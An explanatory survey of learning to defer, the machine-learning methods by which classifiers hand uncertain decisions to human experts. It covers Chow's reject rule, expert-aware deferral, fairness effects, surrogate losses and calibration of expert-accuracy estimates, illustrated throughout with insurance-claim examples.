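# Learning to Defer: When Automated Systems Should Hand Decisions to People

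## What it means for a machine to defer

Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains automated systems to make some decisions themselves and pass the others to a person or, sometimes, to another system. Insurers already use systems of this general kind. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025 and paid simple claims within a few hours. Human experts handle the claims on which the software is uncertain.

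Suppose a pet owner sends a vet's bill to an insurer. The *classifier* is the model that takes in the claim and outputs a decision, here "pay" or "refuse", with a probability for each. The *rejector* is the function that determines, for each claim, whether the classifier's decision stands or a clerk decides instead. The clerk is the *expert*, which in this literature means whoever receives the deferred cases, regardless of skill. A *loss* assigns a number to each outcome, for example 1 for a wrong decision, 0 for a right one, and something in between when the claim takes ten minutes of a clerk's time. The simplest rejector defers whenever the probability attached to the classifier's decision is below a set *threshold*. With a threshold of 80%, the system pays a claim marked "pay, 93%" automatically and sends a claim marked "pay, 64%" to the clerk.

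This works only if the classifier's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that they match observed frequencies: the classifier is right on 80% of the claims it marks 80%, and likewise at every other level. If it is right on only 70% of the claims it marks 85%, those claims still clear the 80% threshold, and the clerk never sees them even though three in ten are decided wrongly. Calibration is not enough, because the probabilities also have to separate easy claims from hard ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a predictor that always reports the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated. For example, a classifier that is right on 90% of claims overall and marks every claim 90% is calibrated, but under an 80% threshold it never defers.

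*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty as reasons a claim can be hard to judge. A claim is ambiguous when the information given to the model doesn't settle it. An honest bill and a padded one may look identical on the form, for example, and no amount of further training data will tell them apart. A claim is novel when it is unlike the training data, as a parrot would be for a model trained on cats and dogs. A threshold on the classifier's own probabilities suits ambiguous claims but may well miss novel ones, because a classifier can extrapolate wrongly and still attach a high probability to the result. One remedy in the survey is a separate rejector that compares each new case with the training data before the classifier is run.

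### Five acts that are easy to confuse

Software that stops short of a decision may be doing any of five things, and the literature does not always keep the words apart.

In the simplest form of deferral, *abstaining*, the system gives no answer and nobody else has to give one. Suppose an insurer's software guesses each dog's breed from a photograph for the company's statistics. If the photograph is too dark, the software leaves the field blank. Hendrickx and colleagues represent abstention as an extra output symbol, which doesn't indicate what happens to the case afterwards.

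A machine *defers* when it passes a decision to a person, who must then make it. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes Facebook and other platforms as moderating content this way, with an algorithm filtering out what is easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screening the rest. So every post still ends up either online or removed.

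A system that *asks a question* keeps the decision. If the vet's bill shows two dates, the software can ask the owner which is the date of treatment, then pay or refuse by itself. Lin and colleagues distinguish asking from deferring on this basis (the system "retains control" when it asks) and tie the choice of action to the kind of ignorance involved. The system should ask the person who made the request if the request is ambiguous, but if it lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or defer, since asking a user who doesn't know it either only wastes time.

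An agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps, *yields control* when it has a person do part of the task. For example, an agent that fills in web forms may hand the browser to its user to sign in to a bank account, then resume once the user has finished. An agent *seeks approval* when it has already chosen what to do and gives a person the chance to veto it. For example, a coding agent may prepare a command that deletes a database, then wait for its user to confirm before running it.

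Scales of autonomy overlap with these five acts but don't match them. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels to grade the risk of agents that companies build in-house, and traces such scales back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea teleoperation. A level describes a standing arrangement, whereas the acts happen at particular moments, and one level can include several of them. At the approver level, for example, the agent turns to its user when it needs permission and when it has failed. When it has failed, it is handing over the problem and may have no proposal for the user to veto.

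Allianz's Project Nemo, which uses several AI agents to process food spoilage claims after storms in Australia, is a borderline case. The agents finish in under five minutes, according to Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz*, and a claims professional then reads a summary and authorises the payment. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* states that payout decisions are never automated. This is formally approval. But suppose that on doubtful claims the agents' recommendations are right 70% of the time, while a professional who works through the file from scratch is right 90% of the time. If she reviews the file and decides for herself, the company has in effect deferred the claim, and accuracy is 90%. If she instead confirms whatever the summary recommends, as she might in the week after a cyclone, accuracy is 70%, though the record still shows a human decision.

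The difference matters for training as well as for accountability. Engineers who used such records to estimate how good the professional is would mix her own judgements with her confirmations. They would conclude that she errs wherever the software errs, so deferring to her gains nothing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open question for agents at the approver level.

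### Chow's rule

The oldest rule for handing off a case comes from machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), C. K. Chow treated the reading of worn or smudged characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The machine could assign a character to a class or reject it, and it was designed to minimise either the expected loss from its decisions or the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and the rule is now called Chow's rule.

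Let a wrong decision cost 1, a right one 0, and a rejection a fixed price $c$, whatever the case. Write $p$ for the probability of the most likely class. Deciding for that class goes wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $1-p$. Rejecting costs $c$. Rejection is cheaper when $1-p > c$, which gives Chow's rule:

$$\text{reject when } p < 1 - c.$$

At $p = 1-c$ the two options cost the same and authors break the tie either way.

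With $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.8. The classifier should decide a claim at 0.95, because the expected cost of doing so is 0.05, below the 0.2 cost of rejection. For a claim at 0.6, the expected cost is 0.4, twice the cost of rejection. With only two classes, the rule is to pay a claim if the probability that it is valid exceeds 0.8, refuse it if that probability is below 0.2, and reject in between. Suppose the classifier puts 600 of 1,000 claims at 0.95, 300 at 0.85 and 100 at 0.6, and that these probabilities are exact.

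| Policy | Claims rejected | Expected errors by the classifier | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reject | 0 | 115 | 115 |
| Reject below 0.8 (Chow's rule) | 100 | 75 | 95 |
| Reject below 0.9 | 400 | 30 | 110 |
| Reject everything | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |

Here, a threshold that is too cautious wastes almost as much as having no threshold. The table also illustrates a result from Chow's second paper, that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 rejects 300 more claims, each with a 15% chance of error, and so removes 45 errors. If the probabilities are right, this calculation doesn't require checking any decisions.

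The rule is of interest only when the penalty for rejecting, $c$, lies within limits. If $c$ is 0, the classifier can reject everything without penalty. If $c$ is 0.5 or more and there are two classes, there is no reason to reject, because a coin toss has an average penalty of only 0.5. The classifier also does not need exact probabilities everywhere. With $c = 0.2$, it matters only which side of 0.8 a claim's true probability falls on, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, as Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) observe in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. Because probability estimates from deep neural networks are often unreliable, they train classifiers to determine only whether the probability is above the threshold.

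Chow's rule uses only the classifier's probabilities and the rejection penalty $c$, so it doesn't account for who takes the rejected case or how accurate that person is. Suppose the classifier gives its most likely label a probability of 0.7 on each of two claims, and the rule rejects both. One is for routine dental work, which the clerk gets right 98% of the time. The other rests on a bill in Polish, which the clerk cannot read, and the clerk is right on such bills 60% of the time. Passing the dental claim to the clerk lowers the chance of error from 30% to 2%. Passing on the Polish one raises it from 30% to 40% and also takes up the clerk's time, so no single value of $c$ fits both claims.

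### From a price to a person

For decades researchers mostly kept the penalty for rejecting a case fixed and worked on the rejector. They usually trained a classifier and rejected the cases where its confidence was low. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) showed that this can be too restrictive and proposed learning a classifier $h$ and a rejector $r$ together, each from its own family of functions. Suppose each case is a point on a line and the best available classifier splits the line at some point $\theta$, with its confidence growing with the distance from $\theta$. A confidence threshold can then reject only a band centered on $\theta$. But the cases that ought to be rejected may be all those to the left of some other point, and a separate rejector can learn that boundary where no such band would fit.

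The objection does not contradict Chow, because his rule is optimal when the true probabilities are available, and a classifier limited to straight-line boundaries does not supply them. In experiments by Cortes and colleagues, the two-function algorithms could notably outperform the best existing confidence-based algorithm. One of their motivating examples is a telephone system that routes difficult calls to a customer representative, but the mathematics represents that person only as the constant $c$.

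In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) gave the field its name and included an outside decision-maker in the model's training objective. Their model can either predict or output PASS, which leaves the case to the decision-maker, who may have information the model lacks. Training minimises the sum of the model's loss on the cases it keeps and the decision-maker's loss on the cases it passes. Madras et al. prove that rejection learning is the special case in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case.

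Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that screens for melanoma but is poor at detecting the non-pigmented kind. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send those patients to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should make the decision itself despite its uncertainty. Similarly, a model that is unsure about some group of defendants might still do better to predict than to defer to a judge who is prejudiced against that group. The researchers tested the idea on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain. In these tests, deferring models made the combined system more accurate and less biased.

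Mozannar and Sontag accept the framework but object that its training method does not let the model adapt to the particular expert. They propose a different surrogate loss, the smooth function that training minimises in place of the error count. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) distinguish methods that learn a separate rejector from methods that add "reject" to the list of classes and abstain when it scores highest. They set both apart from selective classification, which, much like Chow's alternative criterion of 1957, limits the share of rejected cases instead of penalising each one. More recent work has moved beyond one classifier and one expert. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, treats deferral to several experts at once, and lists deferral to changing experts and the routing of single tokens (the word fragments that language models produce)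 as work in progress.

Treating the expert as a person rather than as a set penalty for deferring raises several questions. What rule should decide when to defer if the classifier and the person both make mistakes and the person's time costs money? Can training find that rule from a limited record of the person's past decisions? How closely do real experts, who tire and differ from one another, resemble the ones in the models, and what happens when more cases arrive than they can review? Medical screening offers a test of whether deferral helps outside simulations. Systems that act over many steps raise further questions about when to switch control and when to switch it back, how to hand over before an irreversible mistake, when a robot should ask for help, and what it should do if no one answers. For agents built on language models, researchers also need to test whether the agents escalate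 at the right moments and whether the people who approve their actions catch the bad ones. The hardest case is an agent that works alone for hours, because most of the theory assumes a single decision and an expert available to make it.

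## When the human should decide: comparing errors and price

To take account of who receives a deferred case, Mozannar and Sontag write down the loss of the classifier and the expert together. Let $x$ be the information in a case, $y$ the correct answer, $h(x)$ the classifier's answer and $m$ the expert's. The rejector $r(x)$ equals 0 when the classifier decides and 1 when the expert does. Each wrong decision costs 1, and consulting the expert adds a review cost $c(x)$. The expected loss of the system is

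$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\big(\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}+c(x)\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

Only one of the two terms counts for any given case, so the best rejector picks the cheaper term case by case. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the most likely answer, which the classifier gives, and $q(x)$ the probability that the expert is right on a case that looks like $x$. Keeping the case costs $1-p(x)$ on average, and deferring it costs $1-q(x)+c(x)$. The system should therefore defer when

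$$p(x)\le q(x)-c(x).$$

This rule is Bayes-optimal, meaning that if the probabilities are correct, no other rule using the same information has a lower expected loss. Mozannar and Sontag prove this for the case with no review cost and note that the analysis can easily include one.

Take a review cost of 0.05, so that twenty reviews cost as much as one wrong decision, and three insurance claims:

| Claim | Classifier right | Clerk right | Cost of keeping | Cost of deferring | Best choice |
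|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.08 | Keep |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Keep |
| C | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Defer |

The clerk is two points more accurate than the classifier on claim A, but that is less than the review cost of five points. On claim B, the classifier is close to guessing, and the clerk would do worse. Her advantage exceeds the review cost only on claim C.

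No threshold on the classifier's confidence gives these three answers, because any threshold high enough to defer claim C, at 0.80, also defers claim B, at 0.60. Deferring whenever the classifier's confidence is low is therefore the wrong kind of rule. The comparison of classifier and expert also extends to several experts and to losses other than right or wrong. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds that expert's fee.

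Madras and colleagues tested the difference with a simulated decision-maker that had extra information but was erratic on some cases. In one of their datasets, COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended, they flipped its predictions with 30% probability for defendants below the mean age. This made it less accurate overall than the model. Models that learned to defer passed on more of the older defendants, for whom the decision-maker was reliable, and fewer of the younger ones. At every deferral rate, they made the system more accurate than models trained with a fixed rejection penalty did. The best of them beat both the decision-maker and a classifier working alone, which shows that an expert who is worse on average can still be worth consulting on the cases where they are reliable.

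### When a mistake costs more than a review

It is often more natural to state the two costs separately, as $c_w$ for a wrong action and $c_\ell$ for the labour of a review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, do this in order to measure the thresholds that language models apply in practice. The result is Chow's rule with a rejection price of $c_\ell/c_w$: the agent should escalate when

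$$p<1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If a wrong action costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%.

The formula has no term for human error because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the correct answer as the one the human prefers. For most uses that is too generous. If the reviewer errs at rate $e$, and her errors cost as much as the machine's, escalating costs $c_\ell+e\,c_w$. Setting this against the average cost of acting, $(1-p)\,c_w$, gives

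$$p<1-e-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

With $c_w=4c_\ell$ and $e=0.1$, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. For a case at 70%, acting costs as much as 1.2 reviews on average, while escalating costs 1.4. A company that assumed its reviewers were flawless would escalate this case and pay more on average. At $e=0.25$ the threshold is 50%. The more likely answer to a yes-or-no question always has a probability of at least 50%, so escalating to this reviewer never lowers the average cost.

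If $e$ is the same for every case, the rule is still Chow's, with a higher penalty for rejecting. The rejector needs case-by-case information about the expert only because $e = 1-q(x)$ varies with $x$.

Misjudging the accuracy of the model or the reviewer shifts the threshold for deferring. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the model's confidence shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias, and that the expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction. An overconfident model acts on too many cases. Overrating the reviewer's accuracy by ten points raises the threshold by ten points, which sends her cases the model should handle.

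### What the expert can see

When cases look the same to a classifier but have different correct answers, the best it can do is give the most common answer and get the other cases wrong. A person who can see something the classifier can't can make fewer errors on these cases.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, looked for this kind of advantage in emergency rooms, where physicians decide whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine characteristics such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can worsen bleeding, but a physician can ask about this. Among 3,617 patients, physicians made the right decision 55% of the time and admitted 99% of those who went on to have an adverse outcome. Admitting everyone with a score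 above 2 would have been right 66% of the time and included 97% of the patients who had an adverse outcome.

Although the simple score was arguably more accurate, the physicians were using information that no algorithm restricted to the nine characteristics could have used. To test for this, the researchers paired patients who were alike on those characteristics and swapped the physicians' decisions within each pair. If the physicians had known nothing else relevant, the swaps should have removed errors about as often as they added them. In 1,000 pairs of patients identical on the nine characteristics, 42 swaps added errors and 2 removed them. The result depends on the inputs, and a model that also had the patient's medication list might close some of the gap. The test also ignores the possibility that the decision to admit a patient affects the outcome.

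The rejector must choose before anyone has spoken to the patient, so it can't tell which patients take blood thinners. It can learn how often physicians are right about patients with the same recorded characteristics. This frequency, $q(x)$, averages over everything the physician might find out. If physicians are right for 90% of the patients in a group and the best possible classifier is right for 70%, the rejector should defer on the whole group, including patients whose answers will reveal nothing new, provided a review costs less than 0.2.

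Some evidence suggests that such groups can be found in advance. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) reports that although algorithms often did better than people on average, human judgement could improve an algorithm's predictions for an identifiable subset of nearly 30% of patients in an X-ray classification task.

Deferral wastes information because it gives the decision to one side and ignores what the other knows. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, construct an extreme case. Two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four answers is correct. The model sees only the first fact and the expert only the second. Each can narrow the answer to two possibilities and must then guess, so each is right half the time, and no deferral rule does better. If the model instead asks the expert for the second fact and makes the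 decision itself, it is always right.

Leaving the person to combine the information has worked less well. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that contextual information improved performance but AI predictions, on average, did not (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The researchers conclude that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, cases should usually go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Deferral therefore gives up accuracy in principle, but perhaps not much when the alternative is to rely on a person to weigh the model's prediction correctly.

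### Offsetting an expert's bias

The rule can offset the bias of a prejudiced judge, a case that Madras and colleagues raise. Suppose a model is unsure about a set of bail cases and errs 20% of the time for each of two groups of defendants, while the judge errs on 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. Ignoring review costs, a rule based only on the model's confidence sends every case to the judge, so his bias has its full effect. A rule that compares the model's error rate with the judge's sends him only the first group, so the error rates are 10% and 20%. This halves the gap between the groups without raising the error rate for either.

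The remaining ten-point gap arises because the optimal rule minimises the total number of errors, regardless of who suffers them. Madras and colleagues therefore add a penalty for differences between the groups in false positive and false negative rates. They apply it to the system's final decisions, which include the judge's as well as the model's. When they simulated a strongly biased decision-maker, the deferring models deferred at different rates for the two groups and adjusted how much they deferred overall. This gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than rejection with a fixed penalty. The problem was easier in the simulation than it would be in a court, because the bias was stable and the true outcomes were available. Correcting for a judge's bias with this method requires outcome records that the bias has not distorted.

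A fair expert does not guarantee a fair system either. Mozannar and Sontag trained a classifier to detect hateful and offensive tweets and measured discrimination as the difference in false positive rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The classifier alone scored 0.226, and a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet scored 0.03. A system that deferred by comparing separate confidence estimates for the classifier and the expert scored 0.449, about twice the classifier's score. With a different expert, who made more errors on the other tweets and scored 0.084, the system's score fell to 0.151. Their own training method did not discriminate significantly less than this confidence-based system.

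A classifier and a moderator that are each fair to two groups can be unfair in combination. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts in each group, and the moderator wrongly flags 5% in each. If the rejector sends the moderator all the posts from the first group and none from the second, the false positive rate is 5% for the first group and 20% for the second. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, conclude that engineers should choose the classifier and rejector together and apply the fairness constraint to the final decisions. On two datasets, their method kept to such constraints better than the baselines did.

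### If nobody can state the costs

All these formulas require the burden of a review relative to the harm of an error, which an organisation may not know. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that the two may be measured in different units. A hospital, for example, would have to convert missed tumours into minutes of a radiologist's time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also acknowledge that both quantities may be uncertain or depend on context.

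A team unsure of how the cost of an error compares with the cost of a review can try a range of ratios and see which decisions change. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use six, with a wrong action costing 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 or 50 times as much as a review. If the reviewer never errs, the system should act alone only when its probability of being right is above 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% or 98%, respectively. A case with probability $p$ of being right should go to the reviewer when the ratio is above $1/(1-p)$, which is 2.5 for a case at 60% and 100 for a case at 99%. If a team can agree only that an error costs between 8 and 20 reviews, it can still send every case below 87.5% to the reviewer and automate every case above 95%. The exact ratio matters little unless many cases fall between those thresholds, in which case better cost estimates are worth paying for.

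Another reply is to avoid putting a price on reviews. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two alternatives to stated costs: fix the share of cases the classifier must decide and minimise its errors on them, or fix a tolerable error rate and maximise the share it decides. Franc and colleagues prove that for a classifier that simply abstains, all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on the expected loss. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves a corresponding result for deferral to a person. If experts can take at most a share $b$ of the cases, the best policy defers those where the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold determined by $b$.

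An insurer whose clerk can review 100 of the day's 1,000 claims should therefore send her the 100 on which she is expected to improve most on the classifier. If the smallest expected gain among these is 0.12, the budget implies a review cost equivalent to about 0.12 errors, and a manager who thinks a review costs less than that has a reason to hire another clerk. The threshold never goes below zero, so if the clerk would improve on the classifier for only 60 claims, she gets those 60 and the rest of her time stays free.

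Ties complicate this when many cases look identical to the rejector, because a rule without randomness must treat them all alike. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best such rule within a budget is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. The problem becomes much easier if the rule can choose at random among identical cases.

An insurer with a review budget doesn't need to put a price on a review, but it still has to compare how bad different errors are. Wrongly refusing to pay for an operation may be a hundred times worse than wrongly paying for a vaccination, and the insurer will rank claims incorrectly if it counts the two errors equally. To rank the claims, it also has to estimate from records of the clerk's past decisions how likely she is to be right on each one.

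## Training the classifier and the rejector together

Suppose an insurer's records show the correct decision and the clerk's decision for each past claim. *Staged* training fits the classifier to all the claims first, then fits a rejector that chooses between the finished classifier and the clerk. *Joint* training fits both at once, so it can fit the classifier mainly to the claims that the clerk gets wrong.

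With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the order of training shouldn't matter, because the best classifier gives the most likely answer on every claim, including those that go to the clerk. A simple classifier can't do well on every claim, and staged training may make it more accurate on claims the clerk will handle anyway, at the expense of those the clerk won't. Suppose 600 of 1,000 claims are for dogs and 400 for cats, and the clerk is always right about dogs but no better than a coin toss on cats. The insurer can tune its classifier to be right on 75% of each kind, or on every cat and half the dogs. On its own, the first version makes 750 correct decisions and the second makes 700, so staged training selects the first. Once the dog claims go to the clerk, the first version leads to 900 correct decisions in total, while the second would have led to 1,000.

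Mozannar and Sontag make the same point with two groups of cases and a classifier and rejector that can each draw only a straight line. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, but the classifier is unlikely to do well on it, because in one part of the group the boundary between the answers is a complicated curve, and in the other only information the expert alone has can separate them. In the smaller group, the best boundary is a straight line. A line fitted to all the cases at once will probably fail to separate the answers in either group. The classifier's line should instead fit the smaller group, which the expert may get wrong, while the rejector's line divides one group from the other.

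The possible loss from staged training depends on how flexible the two functions are, as Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, prove for yes-or-no decisions. They measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines in a plane. If the classifier's family has dimension $d_H$ and the rejector's has $d_R$, the extra error $\Delta$ of staged training satisfies

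$$\frac{1}{d_H+1}\le\Delta\le\frac{d_R}{d_H}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the value for the least favourable data and expert, but the most favourable families with those dimensions. With $d_H=99$ and $d_R=10$, it lies between 1 and about 10 percentage points. Both bounds shrink as the classifier becomes more flexible. If the rejector is more flexible than the classifier, the upper bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

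A worst case may be rare in practice, so Charusaie and colleagues also trained networks of increasing size on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated expert was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. The advantage of joint training shrank as the classifier grew, in line with the theorem. Staged training did better when the expert had labelled only a small part of the data, because the classifier could still learn from all of it. Engineers can perhaps train a large classifier without considering the expert, though this doesn't make her less useful to it.

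### Deferral as an extra class

Training usually changes a model's parameters in small steps that each lower the loss. The number of system errors is a poor guide for these steps because a tiny change in the parameters normally changes no decisions. Joint training therefore needs a surrogate loss that varies smoothly and still leads to the right rule.

Mozannar and Sontag build one by treating deferral as one more answer. The model computes a score $g_k$ for each of the $K$ possible answers and a score $g_\perp$ for deferring. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, which gives positive outputs that add up to 1:

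$$a_y=\frac{e^{g_y}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{g_k}+e^{g_\perp}},\qquad s=\frac{e^{g_\perp}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{g_k}+e^{g_\perp}}.$$

The system takes whichever option has the largest output. Ordinary classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log a_y$, where $y$ is the correct answer. This is 0 when the correct answer has an output of 1 and grows without limit as that output approaches 0. Mozannar and Sontag add a term that counts only if the expert's answer $m$ was right:

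$$L=-\log a_y-\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\log s.$$

If the clerk got a claim wrong, the loss is plain cross-entropy, and any probability the model assigns to deferral raises it. If she got the claim right, probability on either the correct answer or deferral lowers the loss, but the more the model assigns to one, the less it has left for the other.

To find where the loss is lowest, average it over all claims that look like $x$. Let $\eta_y$ be the probability that $y$ is the correct answer and $q$ the probability that the expert is right. The expected loss is

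$$-\sum_{y}\eta_y\log a_y-q\log s.$$

At the minimum, shifting a little output from one option to another can't lower the loss, so the ratios $\eta_y/a_y$ and $q/s$ must all equal the same number, $\lambda$. That gives $a_y=\eta_y/\lambda$ and $s=q/\lambda$. The outputs add up to 1, and so do the probabilities $\eta_y$, which makes $\lambda=1+q$ and

$$a_y=\frac{\eta_y}{1+q},\qquad s=\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

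All the outputs share a denominator, so the output for deferring is the largest exactly when $q$ exceeds every $\eta_y$, which is the optimal rule when reviews are free. Suppose a claim is valid with probability 0.6 and invalid with probability 0.4, and a clerk is right on such claims 80% of the time. The outputs are $0.6/1.8=0.333$ for paying, $0.4/1.8=0.222$ for refusing and $0.8/1.8=0.444$ for deferring, so the system defers. If the clerk were right only half the time, the outputs would be 0.400, 0.267 and 0.333, and the system would pay.

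A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it produces the best possible system, given unlimited data and a model that can choose its outputs freely for every $x$. Mozannar and Sontag introduced the first consistent loss for deferral with more than two classes. Using it requires only adding an output to an existing network and changing the loss function. On CIFAR-10 it beat staged training by about one percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images, the margin was 7.8 points (70.1% accuracy against 62.3%), partly because their staged baseline had to train two networks on the same small sample.

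On simulated data modelled on the two-group example, however, the consistent loss did no better than staged training. Its first term, $-\log a_y$, still penalises the classifier for fitting poorly on cases the expert gets right. Mozannar and Sontag therefore multiply that term by a weight $\alpha$ whenever the expert is right. With $\alpha=0$, the classifier learns only from cases the expert gets wrong. Over 200 trials, this version was 6.4 points more accurate than staged training and about as accurate as a benchmark with access to each case's group.

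Any weight other than $\alpha=1$ makes the loss inconsistent, as Verma and Nalisnick (2022) note in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. Consider a claim that is valid with probability 0.95 and a clerk who is right 60% of the time whatever the correct answer. With $\alpha=0$, the same calculation gives an output of 0.60 for deferring and only $0.95\times0.4=0.38$ for paying, so the system defers to the clerk, who is far less accurate than it is.

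### Reading probabilities from the outputs

To decide who is more likely to be right, the system needs only the order of the outputs. If reviews have a price, or if the clerk can take only 100 claims a day, it also needs to know by how much her chance of being right exceeds the classifier's. Solving $s=q/(1+q)$ for the expert's accuracy gives

$$q=\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

For the claim above, $0.444/0.556$ correctly gives 0.8. A perfect expert corresponds to $s=0.5$, so no larger output makes sense. But softmax can produce any value below 1, and $s=0.6$ implies that the expert is right with probability 1.5.

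Estimates of the expert's accuracy often exceed 1. Verma and Nalisnick simulated an expert who was right on 75% of images in five CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the other five. The estimated accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Rounding these values down to 1 made them valid probabilities, but the average calibration error was still 7.6 percentage points, and the expert seemed infallible on all of those images. Such cases would mislead an insurer that ranks claims by the expected benefit of a review. Using $s$ itself as the estimate gave errors above 30 points.

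Their remedy trains $K+1$ separate yes-or-no classifiers on top of the same network, a design called one-vs-all. Each answer has a classifier that learns whether that answer is correct, and one more learns whether the expert is right. With $\phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, the total is

$$\phi(g_y)+\sum_{y'\ne y}\phi(-g_{y'})+\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\phi(g_\perp)+\mathbf{1}\{m\ne y\}\,\phi(-g_\perp).$$

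The estimate of the expert's accuracy is $1/(1+e^{-g_\perp})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. For the running example, the ideal outputs are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. Verma and Nalisnick prove that this loss is also consistent, and in the CIFAR-10 test it cut the calibration error to 3.0 points without a loss of accuracy. The drawback is that each answer has a separate classifier, so the probabilities need not add up to 1.

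Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, attribute unbounded estimates of the expert's accuracy to symmetric losses rather than to softmax. A symmetric loss treats deferral as interchangeable with the answers, but the probabilities of the answers must add up to 1, while the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of them. Cao and colleagues prove that any symmetric loss of Mozannar and Sontag's general form leads to unbounded estimates, even if it doesn't use softmax.

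They keep softmax for the answers alone and estimate the expert's accuracy by

$$\frac{e^{g_\perp}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{g_k}+e^{g_\perp}-\max_k e^{g_k}}.$$

The subtraction removes the most likely answer from the denominator, so deferral and that answer are each normalized against the same remaining answers. Whichever of the two has the higher score therefore also has the higher probability. If the exponentiated scores are 0.6 and 0.4 for the answers and 1.6 for deferral, the expert's estimated accuracy is $1.6/(0.4+1.6)=0.8$, which is correct.

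Cao and colleagues compared the losses on tweets that may contain hate speech and on deliberately degraded photographs, with real people's labels as the expert's decisions. All figures are percentages:

| Loss | Tweets: errors | Tweets: deferred | Tweets: calibration error | Photographs: errors | Photographs: deferred | Photographs: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | 8.7 | 29.8 | 4.0 | 15.1 | 73.6 | 22.9 |
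| One-vs-all | 9.6 | 22.8 | 1.7 | 14.2 | 78.4 | 11.6 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 8.1 | 18.0 | 1.5 | 12.6 | 60.5 | 8.1 |

The differences in workload arguably matter more than those in accuracy. In another test, on photographs in 100 classes, a simulated expert was right 94% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the rest. The original loss and the asymmetric one gave similar error rates, 18.7% and 19.3%, but the original deferred 60% of the images and the asymmetric one deferred 15%. When the researchers capped deferrals at 10%, the original system's error rate rose to 59%, because its classifier was of little use without the expert, compared with 23% for the asymmetric system.

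### When the model is too simple for the guarantee

Consistency assumes a model flexible enough to produce any outputs, so it guarantees nothing for a linear classifier. A more relevant property for simple models is *realisable consistency*. If some permitted pair of classifier and rejector makes no errors, minimising a loss with this property finds such a pair. Neither Mozannar and Sontag's loss nor the one-vs-all loss has this property.

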